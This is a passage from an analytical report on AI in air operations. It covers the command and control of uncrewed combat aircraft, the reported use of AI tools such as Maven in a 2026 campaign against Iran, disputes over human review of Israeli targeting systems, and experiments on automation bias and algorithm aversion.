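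Software can reduce the burden on pilots by accepting broader directives or one directive for a whole group. CSIS expects delegation to help, but warns that aircraft unable to respond to changes themselves would add to pilots' work. Its examples include one fighter with ten CCAs, whereas the October 2026 flight had one fighter with one CCA, so it could not show how much harder directing a second or a tenth would be. *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026) reports that BAE Systems also expects pilots' work to grow to include directing swarms of drones, though the company was showing a prototype helmet display for that job at the time.

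An airborne battle manager avoids some of these problems because they don't have to fly the aircraft, have a larger screen, and are closer to the fight than headquarters. Boeing announced in June 2025 that an operator in an Australian E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft, had directed two of the company's MQ-28 Ghost Bats in flight along with a simulated third. But a radar aircraft is a prime target, and losing it could leave many uncrewed aircraft without a controller.

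The February flight under a ground operator gives only limited support to the command-centre option, because an operator at a test site who is responsible for one aircraft has little in common with a headquarters running a theatre's daily tasking order.

In the example of the damaged base, the best choice of who controls the uncrewed aircraft may change within a single flight. Suppose each of the twelve fighters has two uncrewed aircraft when the runway closes. During the fight a few minutes earlier, a pilot was probably the right person to direct her two. Now that she is short of fuel, she should be thinking about her own landing, and the battle manager is better placed to find somewhere for the 24 uncrewed aircraft to land. Moving control like this requires a clear way to hand it over. Otherwise, the pilot may assume that the battle manager has taken her two aircraft while the battle manager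 assumes that she still has them.

### When the link fails or orders conflict

An aircraft that has lost its link can only follow instructions it already carries. Operators of large military drones usually load a lost-link route before take-off. The aircraft flies to a known point, circles in case the link returns, and eventually goes home. This works well in peacetime, when the priority is to be predictable to other air traffic. In war, the same routine could take escorts away from a pilot who was counting on them, and at the damaged base it would send 24 aircraft back to a cratered runway.

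Human pilots who lose contact act on the commander's intent. CSIS wants CCAs to do something similar and use initiative within the limits of the mission, but somebody has to write those limits in a form that software can apply. For each task, the limits would have to cover how long the aircraft continues without contact, which other airfields it may use, and whether it may still fire. The Pentagon's original 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons partly covered firing. It barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft that had lost communications from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

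CSIS describes a flight of F-35s hunting enemy fighters with the help of CCAs when headquarters learns of a threat to a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. Headquarters redirects the CCAs to protect it, and the F-35s continue at greater risk. CSIS presents this as an advantage of central control, but such a case could easily produce conflicting orders. CSIS doesn't say what should happen if the flight lead has just given the same CCAs a different task, or whether she can refuse to give them up.

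Giving an aircraft two controllers makes it less likely to be cut off but more likely to receive conflicting orders. Suppose the pilot's link works 95 per cent of the time, headquarters' link works 80 per cent of the time, and the two fail independently. Both fail only 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 per cent, of the time, so at least one works 99 per cent of the time. Both work 76 per cent of the time, when two people can give the aircraft different orders. For another 19 per cent only the pilot can reach it, and headquarters may not know that she has changed its task. Jamming would often hit both links together, so the 99 per cent is optimistic.

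Under Air Force doctrine, a working link to an aircraft doesn't by itself give anyone, including an AWACS crew, authority over it. In CSIS's case, an order from headquarters would normally prevail if it came from the air component commander or a delegate. But the aircraft's software can't apply this rule unless engineers build the chain of command into it.

A workable rule would be for each aircraft to obey one controller at a time and for both people to confirm any handover, as two pilots in one cockpit say aloud who has the controls. If headquarters needed the CCAs urgently, it could take them, but the system would warn the flight lead before they left. Orders would also need an expiry time, because jamming could delay a message until the situation it was meant for had passed. If a handover failed halfway, the aircraft should stay with its previous controller. None of this requires AI,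 and the Air Force could test it with the aircraft it already has.

### What air forces are buying

The US Air Force approved both CCAs for production in June 2026, four months early. A fighter pilot first directed one in flight about four months later, so the decision could not have rested on such a test. Military Times reports that the service expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade but didn't disclose the contracts' value or how many aircraft each company will build. By October, the Air Force was aiming for 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 overall, according to Executive Gov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for procurement and $1.37 billion for research and development.

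The Air Force is buying the software separately. Six companies may compete for licences over six years, and Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are in the first round. The service plans to choose one main supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only if the software proves useful in combat roles. A common government-owned architecture is supposed to let the Air Force move software between aircraft.

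This is a sensible way to avoid depending on one company, but it complicates the test evidence. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports that Shield AI's software carried out the F-22 pilot's directives on an Anduril aircraft. If another company wins, the same directive may produce different flying, and pilots would have to relearn what to expect from their wingmen. The Air Force is also preparing a second group of CCAs, for which more than 20 companies remained eligible in mid-2026, according to Defense Daily's *More Than 20 Companies In The Running For CCA, Increment 2*.

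Other countries have similar plans. CSIS's 2024 survey includes Australia's Ghost Bat, an Indian design then approaching flight tests, and the Future Combat Air System, on which France, Germany and Spain had agreed to spend €3.2 billion. It also covers the FH-97A, which China unveiled in 2022 as a partner for its newest fighters, and Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, designed to work with the Su-57. Several of these programmes will have changed since. General Atomics also plans to build versions of its CCA in Germany.

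### From one or two aircraft to a squadron

The X-62A has the longest safety record in these tests, but it covers only 21 flights. If those flights had been independent trials of one finished program, a record of no takeovers would be compatible with a true rate as high as 13 per cent per flight (the value of p for which (1 − p)²¹ equals 0.05). At that rate, a squadron flying 24 sorties a day with nobody on board to take the controls would have about three failures daily.

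The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, nearly 5,000 per flight on average, so the final version had flown far fewer than 21 times. CCAs could have the same problem in service. UA.News reports that Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. That would fix faults quickly, but a squadron commander would need to know whether results from before an update still applied after it.

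A test with one fighter and one CCA cannot produce some of the problems of a larger force, such as congested airspace, crowded radio links and two flights claiming the same CCA. The test has only one pair of aircraft that must avoid each other and share work. Twelve fighters with two CCAs each make 36 aircraft and 630 pairs, although most of those pairs will never come close to each other and good software won't treat them all separately.

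The tests support the claim that software can fly an individual fighter through violent manoeuvres near another aircraft and carry out a pilot's broad directive. They offer much less support for a recommendation about how a whole squadron should form up, because only the October formation flight involved coordination between several real CCAs, and Shield AI published too little about that flight for outsiders to judge it.

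Some of the less publicised exercises may be more useful to a squadron. Air Force Materiel Command describes one at Edwards in April 2026, led by a unit whose job is to let operators develop tactics and procedures early. In July, airmen from the same unit practised refuelling a YFQ-44A at a base in Nevada. A dispersed squadron would have to refuel two types of aircraft every day, with the small ground crews that already limit how far it can spread out.

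Both CCAs were due to take part in Emerald Flag, a larger Air Force exercise, in December 2026. The useful results for a squadron commander would be how often pilots had to repeat or cancel a directive, how many links failed, and what the aircraft did next.

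## AI advice in combat operations

During Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US Air Force personnel carried out 48 runway repairs under missile and drone attack. Anews' *US airmen faced 1,200 alert conditions during Operation Epic Fury* (2026) attributes that count to General Ken Wilsbach, the service's chief of staff, who also said that 500 aircraft flew 10,000 sorties in 38 days. Staff probably faced the problem of a damaged base many times.

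In most public accounts of the campaign, though, AI either delivered intelligence to people sooner or helped them find and rank targets. A program that finds a missile launcher helps a commander decide what to attack, but it doesn't work out which squadron should go, what should escort it or where it should land afterwards. The closest thing to advice on those questions came from the command that runs military transport.

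### The tool that "saved a lot of aircraft"

At a Senate hearing on 12 May 2026, Senator Slotkin asked special operations commanders for examples of AI they were already using. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, described a tool that a small team built on the first day of the war, when they realised that MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft were at risk.

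According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript (2026), the tool takes top-secret intelligence from national sources, lowers its classification to secret and sends it to a cockpit or a Reaper's ground control station. Conley said this takes two to three seconds from detection, compared with 20 to 30 minutes when people did it. An aircraft flying at 200 miles an hour covers more than 80 miles in 25 minutes, so a warning delayed that long could easily arrive too late.

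Conley said the tool had saved aircraft "just to provide better battlefield situational awareness" and did not mention any recommendation, which suggests that crews learned of a threat and decided for themselves how to respond. When he said the team had put humans "on the loop", he meant the people who used to process the intelligence, not the crews. The software took over part of the decision about what secret information to release, but apparently left flying decisions to the people who already made them.

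The evidence for the saved aircraft is one sentence of testimony. Conley said "we have data" but did not present any, and Slotkin moved on to the next general. Conley's written *Statement for the Record* (2026) omits the claim and describes a different AI-assisted tool, which analyses video. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, credits the tool from Conley's testimony with making crews safer, but its source is a press report of the same hearing. No independent check of the claim appears to be public.

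That press report, Military Times' *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026), sets the claim beside the losses. By mid-May, Iranian fire had brought down an F-15E and an A-10, and had reportedly destroyed some 24 Reapers. Three more F-15s were lost to friendly fire over Kuwait, which a warning about Iranian threats would not have prevented. (The article also has nine crew members using the tool, but the transcript has "an MQ-9 crew".)

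These losses don't disprove Conley's claim, since there might have been far more without the tool. Suppose crews turned away after 100 warnings and turning away always removed the danger. The tool saved five aircraft if Iran would otherwise have shot down one in 20 of them, and 20 aircraft if it would have shot down one in five. Nobody observed what would have happened to the aircraft that turned away, so any count of saved aircraft relies on such an estimate. The usual remedy is to compare losses before and after the tool arrived, but the team built it on the first day of the war, so there is almost no earlier period of the war to use for comparison.

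### Maven and the daily air plan

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, flight paths and intelligence reports in one display and picks out possible targets. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has confirmed that the military used it "to conduct strike missions across the entire battle space" and put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days.

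*'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports usage figures from a Pentagon spokesperson. Month to month, classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent and unclassified use by 38 per cent. At one point, users went through about 20 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, in a day. By the article's estimate, a heavy civilian user might use 250,000 a day, so this equals the use of 80,000 such people. The figures are good evidence that staff adopted the tool, but token counts are a poor measure of its benefit to them, because a program that rereads a long report 50 times uses more tokens than one that reads it once.

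The spokesperson also said that Maven can draft possible courses of action. Such drafts would count as advice in this report, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes an online demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed Maven weighing available assets against a threat and offering a commander options. The task resembles the weapon-matching problem from the second DASH experiment. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war.

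Unnamed sources told the Washington Post that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, had produced hundreds of possible targets before the war, with coordinates and a ranking by importance. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays the report, adds that the system assessed the results of strikes afterwards. These reported uses all concern targeting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said publicly that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but he did not identify any system, according to DefenseScoop.

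The air operations centre normally plans sorties and force packages. The centre for the Middle East, at Al Udeid in Qatar, was the first to plan its tasking orders with KRADOS, a cloud-based suite that Defense Daily does not describe as AI. Kessel Run, the Air Force's software office, wants AI in the next generation of these centres. It announced the programme for them on 18 February 2026, ten days before the war, according to *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. It hopes to award a contract in June 2027, according to *Air Force launches program to modernize Air Operations Centers* (Easley, 2026), so the new system can't have planned any sorties over Iran.

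Staff could still plausibly have drafted parts of the plan in Maven and copied them across, since *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. But the confirmed record covers only strike missions in general. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (July 2026) noted in *Beyond Targeting* that an Army corps had used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. Their institute, CSET, recommended putting AI tools into command centres during real operations to find out how best to use them, which suggests that much was still to be learned about using them for work other than targeting.

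The lessons may also become outdated quickly. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months, after a dispute over its possible use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Newsmax names Google, xAI and OpenAI as possible replacements, and their models may make different mistakes.

### Airfields after Spain's refusal

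Early in the war, Spain refused to let the United States use the bases at Rota and Morón. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez told parliament that his government had rejected every flight plan connected with the operation, including those for refuelling aircraft, and American tankers left the country, according to The Aviationist (2026). Basing models handle this problem of host-nation consent badly, and it arose just when the aircraft were needed.

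US Transportation Command (Transcom) moves troops and cargo for the whole American military. Its commander, General Randall Reed, said in April that Transcom had rerouted aircraft through other airfields and spread its fuel over more sites. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) quotes him crediting "some ‘smart’ systems of various kinds" with helping to speed up "the development of options and decisions".

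Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, later explained that some of these systems came from data scientists whom Transcom had moved onto the operations floor, where staff brought them problems and expected a working prototype within 24 hours. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that they built about 33 apps inside Maven in two weeks. One read State Department cables from embassies and summarised those that affected Transcom, such as cables about new limits on bases or overflight. Another took about 15 seconds to give Reed a summary of the past day's movements, including how many were late, which had previously taken four or five people hours.

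The cable-reading software affected which facts people saw when they chose airfields. Suppose 200 cables arrive each day, ten of them matter, and the software misses one in 20 of those ten. It will miss an important cable about every two days, and the summary will not show that anything is missing. Tired staff reading hundreds of pages might well miss more. Someone could estimate how often the software misses important cables by reading a random sample of those it set aside.

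The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* mentions a July report in which Samuelson said that Transcom had used AI agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access. If this is accurate, it is the closest software is known to have come in wartime to advising where aircraft should go. The account is second-hand and does not make clear whether the agents ranked the airfields or only collected facts about them. It also concerns a transport command, whose aircraft need less from an airfield than fighters do.

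Samuelson said that about half of the 33 tools were still in use in the autumn. This figure is more useful than the total because staff tend to stop using tools that don't help them. Nobody outside the command has verified either number or the time saved.

### Ukraine and other air forces

Ukraine has a longer record of using software in war, but the best-known examples don't concern crewed aircraft. Its Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared map, and its engineers have used AI to help drones recognise targets and to guide the drones when jamming cuts the link to the operator. Ukraine's fighters have survived partly because the air force moves them often between airfields. A basing tool is meant to help plan such moves, but public accounts generally attribute the fighters' survival to early warning and mobility, and evidence that AI helped plan the moves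 seems to be lacking.

Evidence from the Gulf also concerns targets. The Washington Institute cites a report that US Central Command used a Maven-like tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets against the Houthis in Yemen. The United States has announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates, but the announcement doesn't show what the software does in combat.

American fighter wings have small AI tools of their own. An official caption to the U.S. Air Force's *Planes over water* credits airmen of the 20th Fighter Wing with an AI tool for analysing weather data that saves more than 85 hours a month. The caption doesn't mention combat, but one of the DASH programs had overlooked weather, so such a tool may be more useful to a squadron than a more ambitious one that drafts whole plans.

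### Speed, scale and victory

Maven's supporters point to the campaign's pace of more than 1,000 targets in the first day and an average of about 340 a day over 38 days. AI probably contributed, but so did 500 aircraft, large stocks of weapons and years of intelligence work on Iran. AI's contribution cannot be separated from that of the other factors because no comparable campaign took place without the software.

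A high pace of operations may not be what a commander needs. Cooper said the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days, but nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argued that the systems help to generate targets but do not address whether striking more of them will win the war. Similarly, a planning tool that helps a wing fly more sorties does not address whether flying more of them will win the war.

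The people with the best information also have reasons to present it favourably. Stanley's office promotes AI across the Pentagon, Palantir sells Maven, and Conley asked Congress for steadier funding in a written statement. Outside critics have less at stake but can't see the classified records. Admissions that go against the speaker's interests, such as Samuelson's that half the prototypes fell out of use, therefore deserve more weight than claims that AI saves seconds.

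### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a school in the southern town of Minab, next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard Corps base. It killed at least 175 people according to Breaking Defense, or more than 165 according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*. The Money.bg article reports that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that an American Tomahawk cruise missile had probably hit the school. People familiar with the findings blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images show that the school had been separate from the base since about 2017. More than 45 Democratic senators wrote to the defence secretary asking for an explanation, and the inquiry was still under way when the article was published.

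Neither account shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. People relied on outdated maps long before AI, and the error may have occurred without any software recommending the school.

The case bears on Stanley's argument for AI, that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. They will seldom miss the same error if they fail independently, but they probably will if both rely on the same nine-year-old record. A basing tool has this weakness too. If its database still lists fuel that another squadron took last week, an officer who checks the plan against that database will find nothing wrong. Showing the date of each important fact beside the recommendation would help, as would asking someone at the airfield.

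### Israel's targeting systems and the dispute over review

The fullest public account of people reviewing large numbers of machine recommendations comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel, which suggests buildings to attack, and another called Lavender, which concerns people. Neither plans air operations, but officers had to decide quickly whether to accept the systems' output.

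In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A manual check of a sample had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and the army approved its use anyway. Some officers described themselves as a rubber stamp. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

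The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts must independently examine each target under international law and its own directives.

The two sides disagree about what Lavender is, but their accounts of human review may be compatible, because the military's reply sets out what analysts must do, while the officers described what some of them did under pressure. A rule can require independent examination even when nobody on a shift has time for it. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes per name, the same list would take more than 6,000 hours, so a proper review would have required many more analysts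 or a much shorter list.

What the officer checks matters as much as how long the check takes. Confirming that a person is male does almost nothing to reveal that the software has mistaken a civilian man for a militant. Similarly, a battle manager who checks only that the recommended runway is open won't notice that the airfield has no missiles for the aircraft about to land there. But a bad choice of airfield often becomes obvious within the hour, while a mistake about who someone was may never be discovered.

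Records of how long each review took, what material analysts opened and how many recommendations they rejected would do much to settle the dispute. The Israeli military has not published such records, nor has the United States for Maven.

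## Studies of how people use machine advice

Without wartime review records, the best evidence on how people use machine advice comes from experiments, where the experimenter knows which advice was wrong and can count how often people followed it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. At the damaged base, it might lead an officer to send four fighters to an airfield that the software wrongly lists as open. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. It might lead an officer to overrule a sound recommendation and pick a nearer airfield that has no fuel.

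Software can also mislead people by failing to raise an alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert appeared. An error of omission occurs, for example, when the software doesn't flag a flight that is short of fuel and nobody else checks. The paper's experiment could measure only errors of commission.

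### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, about ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total.

The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

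*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the F/A-18 and Tornado accidents as a complicated cascade of human and machine failures. It began with an error in an automated decision aid, and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings contributed to it. The Army had therefore largely decided how much to trust the system before either crew saw a target. In the F/A-18 case, the system reported a ballistic missile. The crew in the Tornado case did make an independent check, but it failed at the same time as the software.

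The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite error in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. Stress and lack of time evidently don't always make people defer to the machine. If a navy had responded to the Vincennes by telling crews to trust the system, it would have made an accident like the Tornado's more likely.

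These are case reports, so they help to explain how such errors happen but not how often.

### Pressure, workload and a good record

Checking a plan takes much longer than agreeing with it. When plans arrive faster than an officer can check them, she has to accept or reject some without checking, and her choice will probably depend on how well the software has performed so far.

A tool's good record makes its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 50 plans and found nothing wrong has learned that checking isn't worth the effort. Officers using the best tool in DASH-3, with 97 per cent of its plans valid, would quickly learn the same.

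### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test what makes people follow advice. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more. In most of these they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an adviser described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and then kept their answer or changed it. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

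People who knew little about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since someone who switches from wrong to right has used the advice well. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those who knew little about AI were correct, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew a lot. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

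The harder rounds allowed seven seconds instead of ten and hid one of the aircraft's features completely. In these rounds people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after advice from an algorithm and 4.1 points more often after advice from a person, so they relied more on both kinds of adviser. The experiment can't separate the effects of time pressure and poor visibility, because both changed together, or rule out fatigue, because the hard rounds always came last.

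### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
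| Predicted rate of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages in the third and fifth rows cover only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture. The fourth row's figures are higher than the third's because they leave out the trials where the advice was right.

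The two groups expressed almost the same trust in AI, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, a difference that a survey of attitudes alone would not have shown.

It's less clear that military education caused the gap. The civilians did little better than chance in practice, and people who can identify the aircraft themselves have less need of advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, and the gap remained. But the civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. The researchers say they can't prove that training explains the result. Cadets also have little in common with a tired battle manager who has ten years' experience and firm views on how to use tankers.

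The 44 per cent figure for rejected good advice may be misleading. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted trials in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer. But the percentages rest on 516 trials, and 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, 44 per cent of them with AI advice, would give about 519 in total. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the answer after the algorithm agreed would count as averse to algorithms. Their conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups is doubtful until someone recounts the trials.

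### Israeli personnel and simulated strikes

A larger military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a more realistic tool, a replica of an AI system that helps select targets. Its abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. The abstract contrasts this with widespread fears of automation bias.

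In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

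"Aversion" has a different meaning here than in the West Point experiment. Some participants may have been right to hesitate, because approving fewer strikes on a machine's advice is a mistake only if the strikes were sound. A gap in approvals between two sources doesn't show which one people should have believed.

The result also seems to conflict with the accounts of Israeli officers who said they had approved Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds. Both could be true, because participants in an experiment have time to think and no commander waiting for more targets, while the officers described working under an approval policy that others had set. The experiment measures what people do when the choice is theirs, and officers on a wartime shift do not always have that choice.

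None of these experiments involved planning where aircraft should go, and the published DASH and MASH results don't count either kind of error.

### What officers say about trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed senior officers' opinions, which are easier to collect than their decisions. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read descriptions of a military AI system in a large war, with nine features varied at random, and rated their trust in it. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. It averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.47 for those that put the most civilians at risk.

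The officers trusted systems under full manual control less than those with shared control, so they didn't simply want as much human involvement as possible. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

The officers rated hypothetical systems and never had to accept or reject any advice. An officer who gives a system 0.59 on a questionnaire might always follow its advice, or never use it. Actual use is a better sign of behaviour, but it is also hard to interpret. The War Zone reported in 2025 that, according to a senior official, fewer than 50,000 of the Pentagon's three million personnel used AI in their jobs. Many of the rest may have lacked access rather than trust, and wartime use of Maven has since grown quickly.

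### Pilots who hand over the dogfight

DARPA's *ACE* describes a programme meant to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" how far people trust software in air combat. Calibrating trust means matching it to how well the software performs, so the programme aimed to do more than increase pilots' trust.

In the tests, an AI program handled the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. Air Force test pilots flew L-29 jet trainers, according to I-Connect007's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that the contractor combined physiological data with records of what the pilots did with the system. Physiological data alone would be hard to interpret, because a pilot's racing pulse could come from fear of the software or from the dogfight itself. DARPA does not appear to have published the trust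 measurements.

The best-known result is an anecdote from The War Zone, which reports that in DARPA tests some years ago, at least one pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. The article doesn't name the pilot, date the flight or describe what the assistant was about to do, so he may have prevented an accident or rejected useful help. The X-62A's safety pilots never had to take over, but watching the software was their job. A fighter pilot managing a battle has less attention to spare, and might switch the software off sooner or fail to notice that he should.

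### What a reviewer adds

Suppose software produces 100 plans, of which 97 are valid. An officer reviews them all and rejects one of the three invalid plans and 5 per cent of the valid ones. On average she accepts 97 × 0.95 = 92.15 valid plans and two invalid ones, so about 97.9 per cent of the plans she accepts are valid (92.15 ÷ 94.15).

| Review | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Valid share of accepted plans |
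|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 3 | 97% |
| Officer catches one bad plan | 92.15 | 2 | 97.9% |
| Officer catches all three | 92.15 | 0 | 100% |

In the second row, her approval raised quality by less than one percentage point. She rejected nearly six plans, about five of them good. Those rejections are worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan does more than 4.85 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If she catches all three bad plans, the threshold falls to about 1.6 times.

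The harm from wrongly rejecting a machine's advice depends on the situation. If another valid plan is on the screen, the rejection wastes a few seconds, but the delay could lead to the loss of four fighters if they are almost out of fuel.

The same officer's review would make more difference with a weaker tool. If only 70 of the 100 plans were valid, as with one of the tools in DASH-2, and she still caught a third of the bad ones, her review would raise the valid share to about 77 per cent. So as the software improves, a careless approval step contributes less, and the carelessness becomes harder to notice because nearly all the plans it approves are valid anyway.

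Reviewing plans is also discouraging. An officer who reviews six plans an hour and catches one bad plan in every 100 has one success in about 17 hours of work, and few people stay alert when successes are that rare.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations have the most direct military evidence. In *Black Box Warfare*, adding them reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. That helps when officers would otherwise reject a good plan, but it doesn't establish that they caught more bad ones, which would move the reviewer from the second row of the table to the third. According to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, so a fluent explanation in favour of a bad airfield may do more harm than no explanation.

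An explanation that gives the officer something to check, such as a dated fuel figure, is more useful than one that doesn't, like "best overall balance of risk and readiness."

The aircraft-identification experiments tested a crude form of confidence score. The researchers described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials with the first kind and 4.6 per cent with the second, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between them. (The paper's summary table gives higher overall rates of switching than its text, so the ratio is more reliable than either figure.) Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. But the researchers had made the advice right or wrong independently of the label, so paying attention to the label could not have improved anyone's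 answers, as it usually would in real life.

A score for each plan could be more useful than a label for the whole tool. If an officer has 100 minutes for 100 plans and the software marks ten as doubtful, she can spend up to ten minutes on each of those. This works only if the bad plans are among the ten. Software that lacks relevant information, as the DASH-2 tool lacked information about cloud cover, cannot lower a plan's score to reflect it.

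### A first judgment and planted errors

In both aircraft-identification experiments, all participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, so there was no comparison with people who saw the advice first. A 2021 online experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard provides better evidence on whether answering first helps. Participants tried to improve the nutrition of meals with an AI's help. Designs that forced people to think, including one that required a first answer, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People also tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

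Choices about meals are very different from decisions about fighter squadrons, and the method could backfire. Someone who has committed to an answer may cling to it, which would replace automation bias with aversion to the machine's advice. The method also takes time. Crews in DASH-2 needed 16 minutes to write three options, so asking them to do that first would remove the reason for having the software. A quicker version would ask the officer only which airfield she would choose and what worries her most. That might take half a minute, and air forces could easily test it.

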